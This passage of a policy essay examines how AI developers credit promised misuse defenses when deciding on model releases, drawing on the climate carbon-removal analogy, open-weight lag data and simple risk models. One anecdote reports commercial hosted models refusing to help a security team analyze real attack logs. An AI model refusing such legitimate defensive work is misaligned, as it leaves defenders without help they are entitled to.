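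Developers risk double counting a defense when its capacity is limited, as with a hospital that has 100 intensive care beds or a team that can investigate ten attacks a week. They then need to divide the credit, just as emitters must divide the credit for carbon removal because each tonne removed can cancel only one tonne of emissions. Other defenses can be credited in full by every developer. A software patch still works when several models find the same flaw, and if DNA screening stops half of all attackers, whichever model they use, each developer can fairly halve its risk estimate.

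The example also assumes that the models' risks can be added together. If the five models are nearly identical, an attacker needs only one of them, and the last release may add very little. Developers often rely on marginal risk, the extra risk from a model compared with what is already available. This is a sensible measure for one release, but each release in a series can raise the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope toward accepting progressively more dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases can add up to a substantial one.

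Safeguards can weaken in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes framework language under which a developer may decide, after considering the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, that its own safeguards don't have to be as strong. If two developers do this, each can cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own. This doesn't involve a promised defense, but it has the same flaw as the five reports, because each company's judgment depends on the others and nobody checks the combined effect.

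This would be difficult to check at present. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks usually judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to combine them. In their open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues describe society's resilience as the amount of risk it "can safely absorb". They also advise developers to review periodically whether growing capabilities have changed what is safe to release. But they give no rule for dividing society's capacity to absorb risk among developers, so two companies that followed the framework could each use all of it.

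A common unit for misuse risk would help. Anterola and colleagues propose that companies express this risk as expected harm and estimate it with a shared procedure, so that an outsider could compare the companies' estimates and perhaps add them up. The proposal is furthest along for cyberattacks, but even there the researchers had to choose many of the numbers themselves. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to set a threshold, so in the DNA screening example, developers would have no reliable total from which to subtract the effect of screening.

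Credit might also be divided according to who helped build the defense. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts a method for assessing countries so that it measures what each company contributes. Dividing credit this way could reward companies that pay for defenses. But a company that paid for a third of a screening system hasn't necessarily earned credit for a third of its protection, because attackers using other companies' models will also put demands on the system.

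The sign of imagined offsets is the same defense appearing in several developers' reports, with no indication of how they have divided the credit for it. DNA screening is already a weak example. It appears in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, in the Frontier Model Forum's list of ways to reduce risk, and in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). OpenAI described stronger screening as an addition to its own safeguards, which it kept. None of these documents subtracts a specific amount of risk because of screening, so they are not evidence of double counting.

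Thinking Machines comes closer to the reasoning in the example when it writes that "each new defense lets us open models that were previously too risky to release". This reasoning is sound for one company and a defense that already works. If five companies reason this way about the same defense, they could release five models when the defense has capacity for only one.

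## Checking whether the climate comparison fits the case

Carbon removal was oversold, but that doesn't show a particular AI developer is wrong to count on DNA screening. The two cases differ in several ways, some of which support the developer's position. The comparison is worth making only if the developer's release shares the features that made removal promises dangerous.

### What the two cases share

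In both cases the benefits come early and the harm comes later, mostly to other people. A power company sells electricity this year and its emissions warm the planet for centuries. An AI developer gains customers on release day, and if someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the cost. Commey, whose economic model supplied the timing condition for early access, writes the developer's own interest roughly as:

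developer's payoff = profit − (χ × harm)

Here χ is the share of the harm that the developer pays for. If the law rarely holds developers liable, χ is close to zero and a developer may release more than is good for society. But a company that sells access to a hosted model can also profit from keeping the model exclusive, and it may release too little because it doesn't pay for the attacks that excluded defenders fail to stop. A reviewer has to look more closely at how an AI developer makes its money than at how an oil company does, because an oil company almost always gains from selling more oil.

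The party that makes the promise often doesn't have to keep it. A minister who counts on carbon removal in 2060 will have left office by then. An AI company's executives may still be in their jobs when a promised defense is due, but they usually have less power to deliver it than the minister's government has to deliver removal. A government can pass a law or pay for a removal plant, while a developer can't order a DNA supplier to screen or a hospital to update its software.

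Some steps are also hard or impossible to undo. Published weights are worse than carbon dioxide in this respect, because people can in principle remove carbon dioxide from the air but nobody can recall the weights.

However, the danger from a published model can shrink as defenders fix the flaws it can find, whereas preparing for climate change doesn't make carbon dioxide a weaker greenhouse gas. This difference supports the developer's case, but only to a limited extent, because it depends on defenders doing the work, and users can make a published model more capable with further training or better tools.

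### No agreed total for misuse

The carbon budget lets an outsider add up the emissions in a climate plan and see whether it stays within the budget only by counting on future removal. AI has no equivalent. Even Commey's model, which is unusually explicit, measures welfare in arbitrary units and takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input. It can rank ways of releasing an AI model, but it can't show whether the best of them is safe enough.

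The lack of a budget mostly makes overspending harder to see, though a developer might object that without one there is nothing to overspend. Australia left 38 million tonnes of BECCS out of sight in its climate strategy even though emissions and removal are both measured in tonnes. Overspending is even harder to see when a developer writes that "improving defenses" make a release acceptable, because that claim includes no quantity to check.

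The objection does limit what a critic can prove. A climate scientist can sometimes show that a plan exceeds the carbon budget if the promised carbon removal fails, but a critic of an AI release can usually show only that the developer's own conclusion depends on a defense that doesn't exist yet.

### A window of months

Climate plans rely on carbon removal several decades away, but AI capabilities become widely available much sooner. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as well. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro were released on 4 November, it matched a level that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,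 was 177 days behind.

Those figures are for general ability. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months for the early part of 2026. In cybersecurity the gap seems to be somewhat longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. That puts it six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

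AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and compared different models, so the two cyber estimates don't show that the gap grew between July and October. By either estimate, defenders have less than a year. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so defenders who get private access could have somewhat longer.

The short window has an advantage over the climate case because people can quickly find out whether they were too optimistic. For example, Lambert (2026), who generally favors open models, reconsiders a prediction in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos model had accidentally become open-weight in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence of new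 harm. A surge of critical software flaws and reported hacks, which people called "Black October", followed within a few weeks. Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

The surge doesn't show that open models caused the hacks, and Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Still, new evidence for testing a forecast about society's ability to cope arrived within weeks, while climate modellers who assumed large amounts of BECCS had no comparable test for years.

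A developer also loses less by waiting when the window is short. If DNA suppliers will finish a screening system in four months, a developer who is confident of that date can delay the model's release until then and lose only the benefits of an earlier release. The world, by contrast, can't stop emitting while it waits for carbon removal. So when a developer asks for credit for a defense that is almost finished, it is reasonable to ask why the release can't wait.

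If the defense is two years away, waiting may not work either, because someone else will probably have published a similar model by then.

### When someone else will release anyway

Each tonne of emissions a small country avoids is a tonne less in the air, unless the fuel it didn't buy gets burned elsewhere. That larger countries will keep burning coal is therefore a weak excuse for the small country to keep emitting. An AI developer may have a better excuse for releasing a model, because withholding it may achieve almost nothing if attackers can download an equally good one. This difference is probably the most important way the climate comparison can mislead.

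Commey's model helps to work out when withholding is worthwhile. It starts with a dangerous model that already exists and compares four policies:

- keep the model behind a controlled service;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish the weights with safeguards;
- publish the weights with almost no safeguards.

If the developer withholds the model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute, while casual attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The model gives each group that is searching a constant rate, λ, of finding a substitute, so that after t years:

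chance of still having no substitute = e^(−λt)

Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once, so the chance that members of a group would otherwise still lack a substitute measures how much the release adds for that group. With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year. The figure would be close to 100% for casual attackers, who hardly search.

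Withholding a model therefore does a lot to stop casual attackers but little to stop skilled ones who would soon find another. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding the model takes nothing away from that state and may leave its targets without a useful tool. But releasing it could still help thousands of less capable criminals.

Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was the best option in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Safeguards matter even though a skilled attacker can remove them, because they still deter some casual misuse. Controlled access was the best option in 38.2% of cases where casual misuse was in the highest quarter of its range, but in only 2.5% where it was in the lowest. The speed at which skilled attackers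 found substitutes mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest.

These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey tried, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening or narrowing the ranges moved the share for controlled access from 32.3% to 7.7%. The search times are also assumptions, and Raschka's 93 days can't replace them, because an attacker might steal a model before any open equivalent exists or be unable to run the open one. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running it.

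A developer can sometimes make a good case that a release adds little risk because an equivalent model is coming anyway. But a developer who makes that case can claim very little credit for future defenses. If the equivalent model will appear in three months, releasing now adds three months of risk, and a defense due in two years can't prevent attacks during those months.

The exception is harm that starts early and appears late. Someone could use the model to make a pathogen in the second month and keep it for three years, by which time a new vaccine might limit the damage. For most cyberattacks, though, a developer who says "they will have it by March anyway" should not also subtract the harm that a defense planned for the following year might prevent. If the release is justified, it is only because attackers would soon have a substitute.

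A reviewer also needs some evidence about the substitute. "Someone will release it" is a forecast, and developers can make it come true if they all act on it. A named model with a release date is much better evidence than a general trend.

### When defenders need the model to build the defense

People can learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air without emitting more of it. But a company that maintains hospital software may need a dangerous AI model to find the flaws that attackers would find with it. In that case, withholding the model from everyone delays the defense.

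*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for people to install it. Each week, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. Once the patch is out, about another 11% of users install it each week. The attacker can also study the patch to learn what it fixes.

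A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances for several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor Mythos Preview. Adding up the average time for each step gives:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker can exploit the flaw after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
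| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

These times exclude the option of studying the patch and apply only if access stays the same throughout the race. Giving both sides the newer model makes both faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. The attacker has fewer steps, and Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. The defender gets ahead only if it receives the model first.

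The full version of the race, in which each side chooses its moves and users install patches slowly, gives a similar result. When both sides moved from the much older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender ended up hardly better off. Giving only the defender early access reduced its losses by more than a quarter compared with giving the model to both sides. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for this release would have been about 24 weeks.

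The 24-week figure is much less certain than the general pattern. The chances of success come from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and the best length depends on an assumed cost of delay. The attacker also has no way to steal the new model or find a substitute during the head start, although Commey's model is about that possibility. Twenty-four weeks (168 days) is slightly shorter than Epoch AI's six- to seven-month cyber gap but much longer than Raschka's 93 days, so another developer's open-weight release could end the head start early.

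The claim that defenders need the model is therefore a good argument for giving it to defenders, but not yet for giving it to everyone on the same day.

Still, private programs can leave some defenders out, and a hosted model may refuse to help them. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company's security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

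This shows that an open model can be useful to a defender in an emergency. But the model that helped was already public, and the incident doesn't show that defenders needed a newer or more dangerous one. Commey suggests that organizations could also keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own systems. That would work well for a large company or a national response team, but less well for a small hospital that gets overlooked.

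### Attackers change their methods

New AI misuse defenses face attackers who study them and look for ways around them, while carbon removal plants do not. Even a fix can help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

How much this matters depends on who has to respond. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defense built to block one attack can go on to block millions of others. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a hospital can't adapt within a week, as ransomware criminals can. Both could be right, because an email provider can protect all its customers by updating one filter, while a hospital may have to test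 every change on old equipment that it can't switch off.

Climate defenses face changing conditions too. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2022) discusses a barrier planned to protect Houston from storms like Hurricane Ike. It might take another 20 years to build, by which time the sea could be a foot higher and hurricanes more intense. Dessler thinks the barrier might then give only limited protection.

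Engineers can respond to a rising sea by building the wall higher than they need today. Such a safety margin is harder to build against an opponent who chooses where to attack. If most DNA suppliers screen well, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. So a test result for a misuse defense goes out of date, unlike the benefit of a tonne of carbon that stays stored. On this point, a promised defense deserves less trust than the comparison with carbon removal suggests.

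### Models that the developer can withdraw

A developer that hosts the model itself can offer it now and withdraw it if the promised defense doesn't arrive, so the model need not stay available without that defense. A comparable climate rule would have let a "capture-ready" coal plant run for two years, then required it to close unless its owner had fitted the capture equipment. Under that rule, the promise of carbon capture would have done much less damage.

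A developer that can withdraw a model may still be unwilling to. By the time a defense misses its deadline, customers may have built products on the model and the developer may depend on the revenue. A developer that wants to rely on withdrawal should say beforehand what would make it withdraw the model.

The option to switch off a hosted model also loses value over time. If open-weight models catch up in six months, switching off the hosted version after a year will stop few attackers who are willing to look elsewhere. Switching it off within those first six months could still have prevented a lot of harm, and an open-weight developer doesn't have that option. The climate comparison therefore fits an open-weight release of a model well ahead of other open-weight models much better than it fits a hosted release with a clear condition for withdrawal.

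### The opposite mistake

A reviewer can also worry too much about misplaced hope. For years, many people who wanted emission cuts were reluctant to discuss adaptation, such as building sea walls. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) recall in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* that policymakers in the 1980s treated adaptation as an important option. It then became suspect because it seemed to offer an excuse for emitting more. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to become US vice-president, called adaptation "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time to save our skins".

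Pielke and colleagues argue that this attitude was a mistake. Emission cuts would take decades to affect the climate, and people were becoming more exposed to disasters for reasons that had little to do with emissions, such as building on coasts. Poor countries, which would suffer most, were asking for help with adaptation.

Pielke and colleagues' best example is from the Philippines. The sea there was expected to rise by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, but people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. Policymakers had started to worry about the sea but were mostly ignoring the pumping. The researchers blame a habit of treating adaptation as one of the costs of failing to cut emissions. This leads officials to fund protection only against the part of a danger that climate change adds, even when most of the danger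 has other causes.

Gore later gave up the objection. Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him as saying, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", and then that he had changed his mind. Pielke's *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008) calls the assumption that support for adaptation must reduce support for emission cuts one of the "most insidious" in the debate.

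More recent writers have gone further. In *Effective climate action must integrate climate adaptation and mitigation*, Howarth and Robinson (2024) want governments to plan adaptation and mitigation together. *Introduction: Facing a World in extremis* makes the hopeful argument that adaptation could increase support for climate action, because people can see its benefits locally and fairly soon. For example, residents of a town that builds a flood wall may start to take climate change more seriously.

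That is plausible, but these works offer arguments rather than experiments. The nearest experiments are on solar geoengineering and carbon removal, and they usually found that reading about the technology had little effect on the public's support for emission cuts. People might react differently to sea walls. Although Pielke and colleagues make a convincing case that governments neglected adaptation, they don't show how much more governments would have spent without the taboo. Studies of mitigation deterrence also lack this kind of comparison.

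Something like the taboo could develop in AI. Bernardi and colleagues observed in 2024 that work on the risks of advanced AI focused mostly on changing or restricting the models and less on preparing society. Like Toner, they thought restriction would become harder as training got cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. If dangerous capabilities spread this way, society will need defenses no matter how cautious any one developer is.

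Giving those defenses no credit until they work shouldn't directly reduce their funding, because a release review doesn't decide a government's budget. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to collect software flaws found with AI and pass them to the people who can fix them. According to Commey, it has begun taking in reports but has not published figures on how many flaws get fixed. A reviewer can give Gold Eagle no credit yet and still think it deserves more money.

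Withholding credit may even encourage a developer to invest. A company has a reason to help finish DNA screening if it can't release its model until the screening works. It loses that reason if it can release the model as soon as a minister announces the screening.

The incentive is weaker for slow projects that protect everyone. A company may decide not to spend $50 million on a three-year defense if its rivals will benefit just as much and will probably publish similar models before the project ends. Refusing credit in such cases could reduce private investment, but crediting a promise would be an odd remedy because the company could collect the credit at the start and then lose interest. Public funding, or an agreement among developers to share the cost, would address the problem more directly.

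The Philippine example suggests another way to protect investment in defenses. Most of the defenses are worth building even if the developer never releases the model, because many hospitals ran insecure software long before AI could find its flaws, and DNA suppliers had reason to check their customers before chatbots were available. If policymakers justify these defenses only by the extra danger from AI, they will probably spend too little on them.

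### A checklist for a particular release

1. **Does the argument need a defense that doesn't work yet?** If it holds up without one, the climate comparison is irrelevant.
2. **Could the developer wait?** If the defense should be ready before an equivalent model appears elsewhere, a short delay is safer than a promise.
3. **Who will have an equivalent model anyway, and when?** Ask about casual attackers separately from skilled ones. A defense that arrives after the substitute can do little about the harm that the release adds.
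4. **Do defenders need this model to build the defense?** If so, find out whether they can have it before everyone else, and whether small organizations are included.
5. **Can the developer withdraw the model?** Look for a stated condition for doing so, and check that withdrawal would still make a difference by then.
6. **Who will keep testing the defense as attackers change their methods?** One good result before release is not enough.
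7. **Who has to deliver the defense, and who gets hurt if it is late?** The climate comparison is closest when the developer is neither.
8. **Would the defense be worth paying for without the release?** If so, the developer's failure to get credit for it is no reason to cut its funding.

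## Discounting a defense that may not arrive

Some arguments for release depend on giving credit to a defense that isn't working yet. If the defense has an 80% chance of working in time, in some cases it deserves 80% of the credit it would get if it were certain to work. In others it deserves less, and sometimes none. Climate modellers have faced the same problem with carbon removal.

### Planning emission cuts when removal might fail

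Climate scenarios usually treat future carbon removal as certain. Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture*, criticize scenarios for often overlooking the uncertainties of direct air capture, whose large-scale use remains speculative. Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, examined how much the uncertainty about removal matters. They used the integrated assessment model TIAM-Grantham to find the cheapest way to have a 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C or 2 °C.

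In the first scenarios, planners know from the start whether carbon removal will be available, which is the usual assumption. To limit warming to 1.75 °C, the cheapest plan emits 28.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 with removal and 12.1 billion without it. So removal that is certain to arrive allows an extra 16.5 billion tonnes of emissions that year.

Next, the researchers assumed that removal would either work fully or fail completely, and that planners would have to choose their cuts for the 2020s before learning which. The model finds the plan with the lowest average cost across both outcomes, a method called stochastic optimization. With an 80% chance of success, the best plan emits about 12 billion tonnes in 2030, almost the same as if removal were impossible. Giving removal 80% of the credit would instead put emissions at about 25 billion tonnes. Even a 10% chance of failure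 raises the cut over the decade from 30% to 70%, as the researchers explain in Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021).

With a 1.75 °C goal, the credit disappears because later cuts can't make up for failed removal. If the world emits 28.6 billion tonnes in 2030 and removal then fails, no pathway in the model stays within 1.75 °C. A plan has to meet the goal whether or not removal works, so even a small chance of failure rules out the slower cuts. With a 2 °C goal, failure is expensive but later cuts can make up for it, so planners need fewer extra cuts in 2030. Grant and colleagues find that a 20% chance of failure calls for 3 to 17 billion tonnes of extra cuts in 2030, with the top figure applying to 1.75 °C.

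That top figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that the goal can't be missed, whereas real governments miss goals regularly. A planner who could accept a small chance of slight overshoot would give removal some credit. The 1.75 °C result therefore doesn't show that an 80% chance of removal is worthless.

Another model produced a milder result. The Finnish Meteorological Institute says a 2024 study by its researchers shows that cautious assumptions about carbon removal can lead to more cost-effective policy. But in that study, wrong guesses about removal changed total costs only a little when planners knew how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Wrong guesses were much more expensive when planners were uncertain about that too, because removal could then fall short when a strong climate response made it most necessary.

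Grant and colleagues' last set of runs follows short-sighted planners, who act on one assumption about removal and then have to live with what happens. The results for 1.75 °C were:

| What planners assume in the 2020s | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal is coming | It fails, but each decade they expect it in the next | Emissions exceed the budget by over 400 billion tonnes, and warming exceeds the goal by about 0.3 °C |
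| Removal is coming | It fails, and they try to catch up with faster cuts | The model finds no solution |
| Removal isn't coming | It works, and they slow their cuts | They meet the goal, and fossil fuel use stays level for 40 years before it declines |
| Removal isn't coming | It works, and they keep cutting anyway | Warming in 2100 is about 1.2 °C |

The first row shows substitution and failure repeated every ten years. Across both temperature goals, these failed bets lead to warming of 0.2 to 0.3 °C above the goal. The third row shows that planners who were too cautious can relax later, which is the main attraction of caution here, since they can't reverse a failed bet.

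Caution is still expensive. Without removal, meeting the 1.75 °C goal costs about 3% of world economic output over the century instead of 1%, and the cost peaks at 5% to 6% in the mid-2030s. Grant and colleagues accept that poorer households could bear too much of this cost. They also accept that some ways of cutting emissions, such as those for long-distance transport and heavy industry, are uncertain, although they treat only removal as uncertain in their model runs.

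The study's timeline is out of date. Even the most ambitious scenarios in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) typically cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 to only about 7 billion tonnes below their 2020 level. The world will not reach 12 billion tonnes by 2030. The earlier study's finding that a fairly small chance of failure can remove most of the credit still holds.

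### What a discount rate does to a promise

In everyday speech, to discount a promise is to trust it less. A discount rate in a climate model works almost the other way round, because a higher rate makes later removal look cheaper. Grant and colleagues show how much this matters when planners know for certain whether removal will work:

| Discount rate | 2030 emissions with removal | 2030 emissions without removal | Difference |
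|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 billion tonnes | 10.7 billion tonnes | 9.4 billion tonnes |
| 3% | 24.2 billion tonnes | 11.4 billion tonnes | 12.8 billion tonnes |
| 5% | 28.6 billion tonnes | 12.1 billion tonnes | 16.5 billion tonnes |

When scenarios include carbon removal, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% adds 8.5 billion tonnes to emissions in 2030. The rate makes little difference without removal, because the carbon budget then leaves planners almost no choice about when to cut. Much of the credit given to removal in these scenarios therefore comes from placing less weight on the people who will pay for it.

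The choice of discount rate also affects the headline result. Grant and colleagues used 5% because other modellers often use high rates. At 1%, planners who are sure removal will work already allow only 20.1 billion tonnes of emissions, so adding the risk of failure could require at most about 9 billion tonnes of extra cuts rather than 17.

The discount rate matters much less for an AI release. At 5% a year, harm two years from now still counts for 91% of the same harm today. A developer may discount its own future revenue far more steeply, but that is no reason to give less weight to harm to a hospital's patients. Over periods this short, nearly all the discount on a promised defense should come from the chance that it fails or arrives late.

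### A small model of a release

There is no equivalent of TIAM-Grantham for AI releases, but simple algebra shows how a defense with an 80% chance of arriving can earn less than 80% of the credit. The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A release would create 10 units of risk above what the developer tolerates. A promised defense would remove 6 of those units with probability p and none otherwise. The developer can also restrict the release now, for example by limiting who gets access, which removes x units. The remaining excess risk is 4 − x if the defense arrives and 10 − x if it doesn't.

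Restricting the release costs 2.5x², which rises faster and faster because the developer uses the cheapest measures first. An excess risk of r units costs r³/3, so doubling the excess makes it eight times as bad. The developer wants the x that minimizes the average total cost:

2.5x² + p(4 − x)³/3 + (1 − p)(10 − x)³/3

At the best x, a little more restriction costs exactly as much as it saves on average:

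5x = p(4 − x)² + (1 − p)(10 − x)²

Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives:

x² − (25 − 12p)x + (100 − 84p) = 0

The smaller solution is the one that makes sense here, since the other would restrict the release by more than 10 units.

| Chance that the defense arrives | Best restriction now (x) | Restriction saved by the promise | Share of full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.38 | 3.62 | 100% |
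| 80% | 2.55 | 2.45 | 68% |
| 50% | 3.82 | 1.18 | 33% |
| 0% | 5.00 | 0 | 0% |

(The equation fails when p is above zero but below about 0.44. The best restriction is then more than 4 units, so the arrival of the defense would bring the risk below the developer's tolerance, and the formula would wrongly count that as a negative cost.)

So a defense with an 80% chance of arriving lets the developer drop only 68% of the restriction that a certain defense would. The figure is below 80% because the developer keeps some extra restriction as insurance against the one-in-five chance that the defense never arrives, when each additional unit of risk does the most damage.

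A defense that is certain to arrive but delivers only 80% of what its builders promised, or 4.8 units instead of 6, gives the same average protection as one with an 80% chance of delivering all 6. But the equation becomes 5x = (5.2 − x)², which gives x = 2.02, and the defense earns 82% of full credit. A developer who says "we expect to get 80% of the benefit" should therefore specify whether it means a certain 80% or an 80% chance of the full benefit. For the same average coverage, a screening system that will certainly cover most DNA orders is worth more than one that might cover all of them or never start operating.

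In this example, the gap between 68% and 80% matters little. If the developer gives the defense 80% credit, its average total cost is only about 2% above the minimum, so proportional credit is a decent rule of thumb here. The serious mistake is to treat a probable defense as certain, which puts the cost 17% above the minimum.

### The shape of the loss decides the discount

The 68% depends on the cubes. Replace them with squares and the developer minimizes:

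2.5x² + p(4 − x)² + (1 − p)(10 − x)²

The best restriction is now x = (20 − 12p)/7. It falls linearly with p, the chance of success, so a defense with an 80% chance gets exactly 80% of the full credit. This proportionality holds as long as some excess risk remains whether or not the defense arrives, as it always does with these numbers.

If damage grows with the square of the excess risk, doubling the excess still makes it four times as bad, so the developer in this version also worries about large risks. But the damage from each additional unit of risk rises at a constant rate as the excess grows, so only the average excess affects the decision. If damage grows with the cube, the damage from each additional unit rises at an increasing rate, so the bad case counts for more than its probability suggests.

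Economists know this condition from the theory of saving. When their future income becomes uncertain, people who dislike risk save more only if the value of an extra unit of money rises at an accelerating rate as they get poorer. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1990) gives a way to measure the strength of this motive to save. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked a similar question about potentially toxic substances and concluded that scientific uncertainty justifies using less immediately only under conditions that are plausible but "quite restrictive".

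The release test in the opening section of the comparison sets a limit on expected harm, which is an average. Under that test, an 80% chance of removing 6 units of risk is worth 4.8 units, so proportional credit is correct. The developer restricts the release enough to remove the other 5.2 units and passes. But the actual risk will be 1.2 units below the developer's tolerance if the defense arrives, and 4.8 units above it if it doesn't.

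Someone who finds that unacceptable may want a hard ceiling, which requires the risk to stay within tolerance whatever happens. The developer then has to remove all 10 units itself unless the defense is certain to arrive. Even a 99% chance of arrival gets no credit, for the same reason that an 80% chance of removal got almost none under the 1.75 °C goal.

A ceiling that has to hold with a stated level of confidence gives a promised defense either full credit or none, even though it sounds like a compromise. If the required confidence is 75%, a defense with an 80% chance of arriving gets full credit and one with a 74% chance gets none. This gives a developer a strong reason to argue over a few percentage points that nobody can measure.

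| How the reviewer treats excess risk | Credit for an 80% chance | Credit for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average has to be within tolerance | 80% | 50% |
| The loss grows with the square of the excess | 80% | 50% |
| The loss grows with the cube of the excess | 68% | 33% |
| The risk must never exceed tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| The risk must stay within tolerance with 75% confidence | 100% | 0% |

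Two reviewers can therefore agree about a defense and its chance of success but give it very different amounts of credit, because they disagree about how bad it would be not to have it.

The row that fits a real release probably depends on the kind of misuse. For ordinary online fraud, twice as many scams do roughly twice as much damage, so proportional credit seems fair. Harm from attacks on hospitals can grow faster than the number of attacks, because ambulances can take patients elsewhere if criminals shut down one hospital, but not if they shut down every hospital in the region. Harm from a pandemic can also grow faster than the number of cases once hospitals run out of beds. The discount should probably be steeper in these cases, although nobody has measured how steep.

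Climate research suggests that the discount may also be steeper when the target is stricter. Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, studied uncertainty about the climate, not about whether removal will work. They compared planners who know how the climate will respond with planners who must choose one policy for 600 possible responses. For a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C, the second group needs a 2030 carbon price only 8% higher than the first. For 1.5 °C, the difference is 64%.

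The increase was 138% for a strict limit on thawing permafrost, which scientists understand less well. It was small for a limit on the rate of sea level rise because that rate can fall again, even though it is also very uncertain. Gasser and colleagues conclude that more precaution is needed when the goal is stricter, when less is known, or when the change is harder to reverse. By the same reasoning, a promised defense should get less credit toward an open-weight release, which nobody can recall, than toward a hosted one.

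### Where the 80% comes from

All of this assumes we know the chance of success. The most natural way to estimate it is to count how many similar promises were met at the promised scale and date. Nobody seems to have published such a count for misuse defenses.

Novel carbon removal grew by about a tenth of what company announcements had implied for 2022 to 2025. That record is a warning about relying on promised defenses, but an AI developer can't simply apply the same figure to them. It measures the share of promised growth that companies delivered, not the chance that a promise succeeds, and DNA screening systems are very different from carbon dioxide pipelines.

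Even a good count would leave the on-time rate uncertain. If eight of ten comparable defenses arrived on time, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, because ten cases are so few. In the model with cubes, that range corresponds to 28% to 95% of full credit.

Someone also has to decide which projects count as comparable. A national DNA screening system is a biosecurity measure, a government computer project and a rule that private companies have to follow. Each category could have a different success rate, so it is safer to choose the category before seeing the rates, because a developer who chooses afterward can pick whichever rate they prefer.

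Breaking the promise into steps often helps. Suppose a screening system has a 90% chance of getting its money. If it does, it has an 80% chance of opening on time, then an 80% chance that enough suppliers join, and then an 80% chance of holding up against people who try to get around it:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46

Each step looks likely to succeed, but the chance that all of them succeed is slightly below half, and in the model with cubes the whole gets only 29% of full credit. Failure at one such step, getting local consent, was enough to stall the Midwestern carbon pipeline.

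Where there is no useful record, a reviewer can ask experts. In *The policy implications of an uncertain carbon dioxide removal potential*, Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) surveyed experts on how much removal is feasible from BECCS, direct air capture and forests, then put the range of their answers into a climate model. In the model, high uncertainty led to extra cuts in 2030 equivalent to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A survey like this can capture partial success as well as complete failure, but its weakness is that the people who know most about a defense are often the ones building it.

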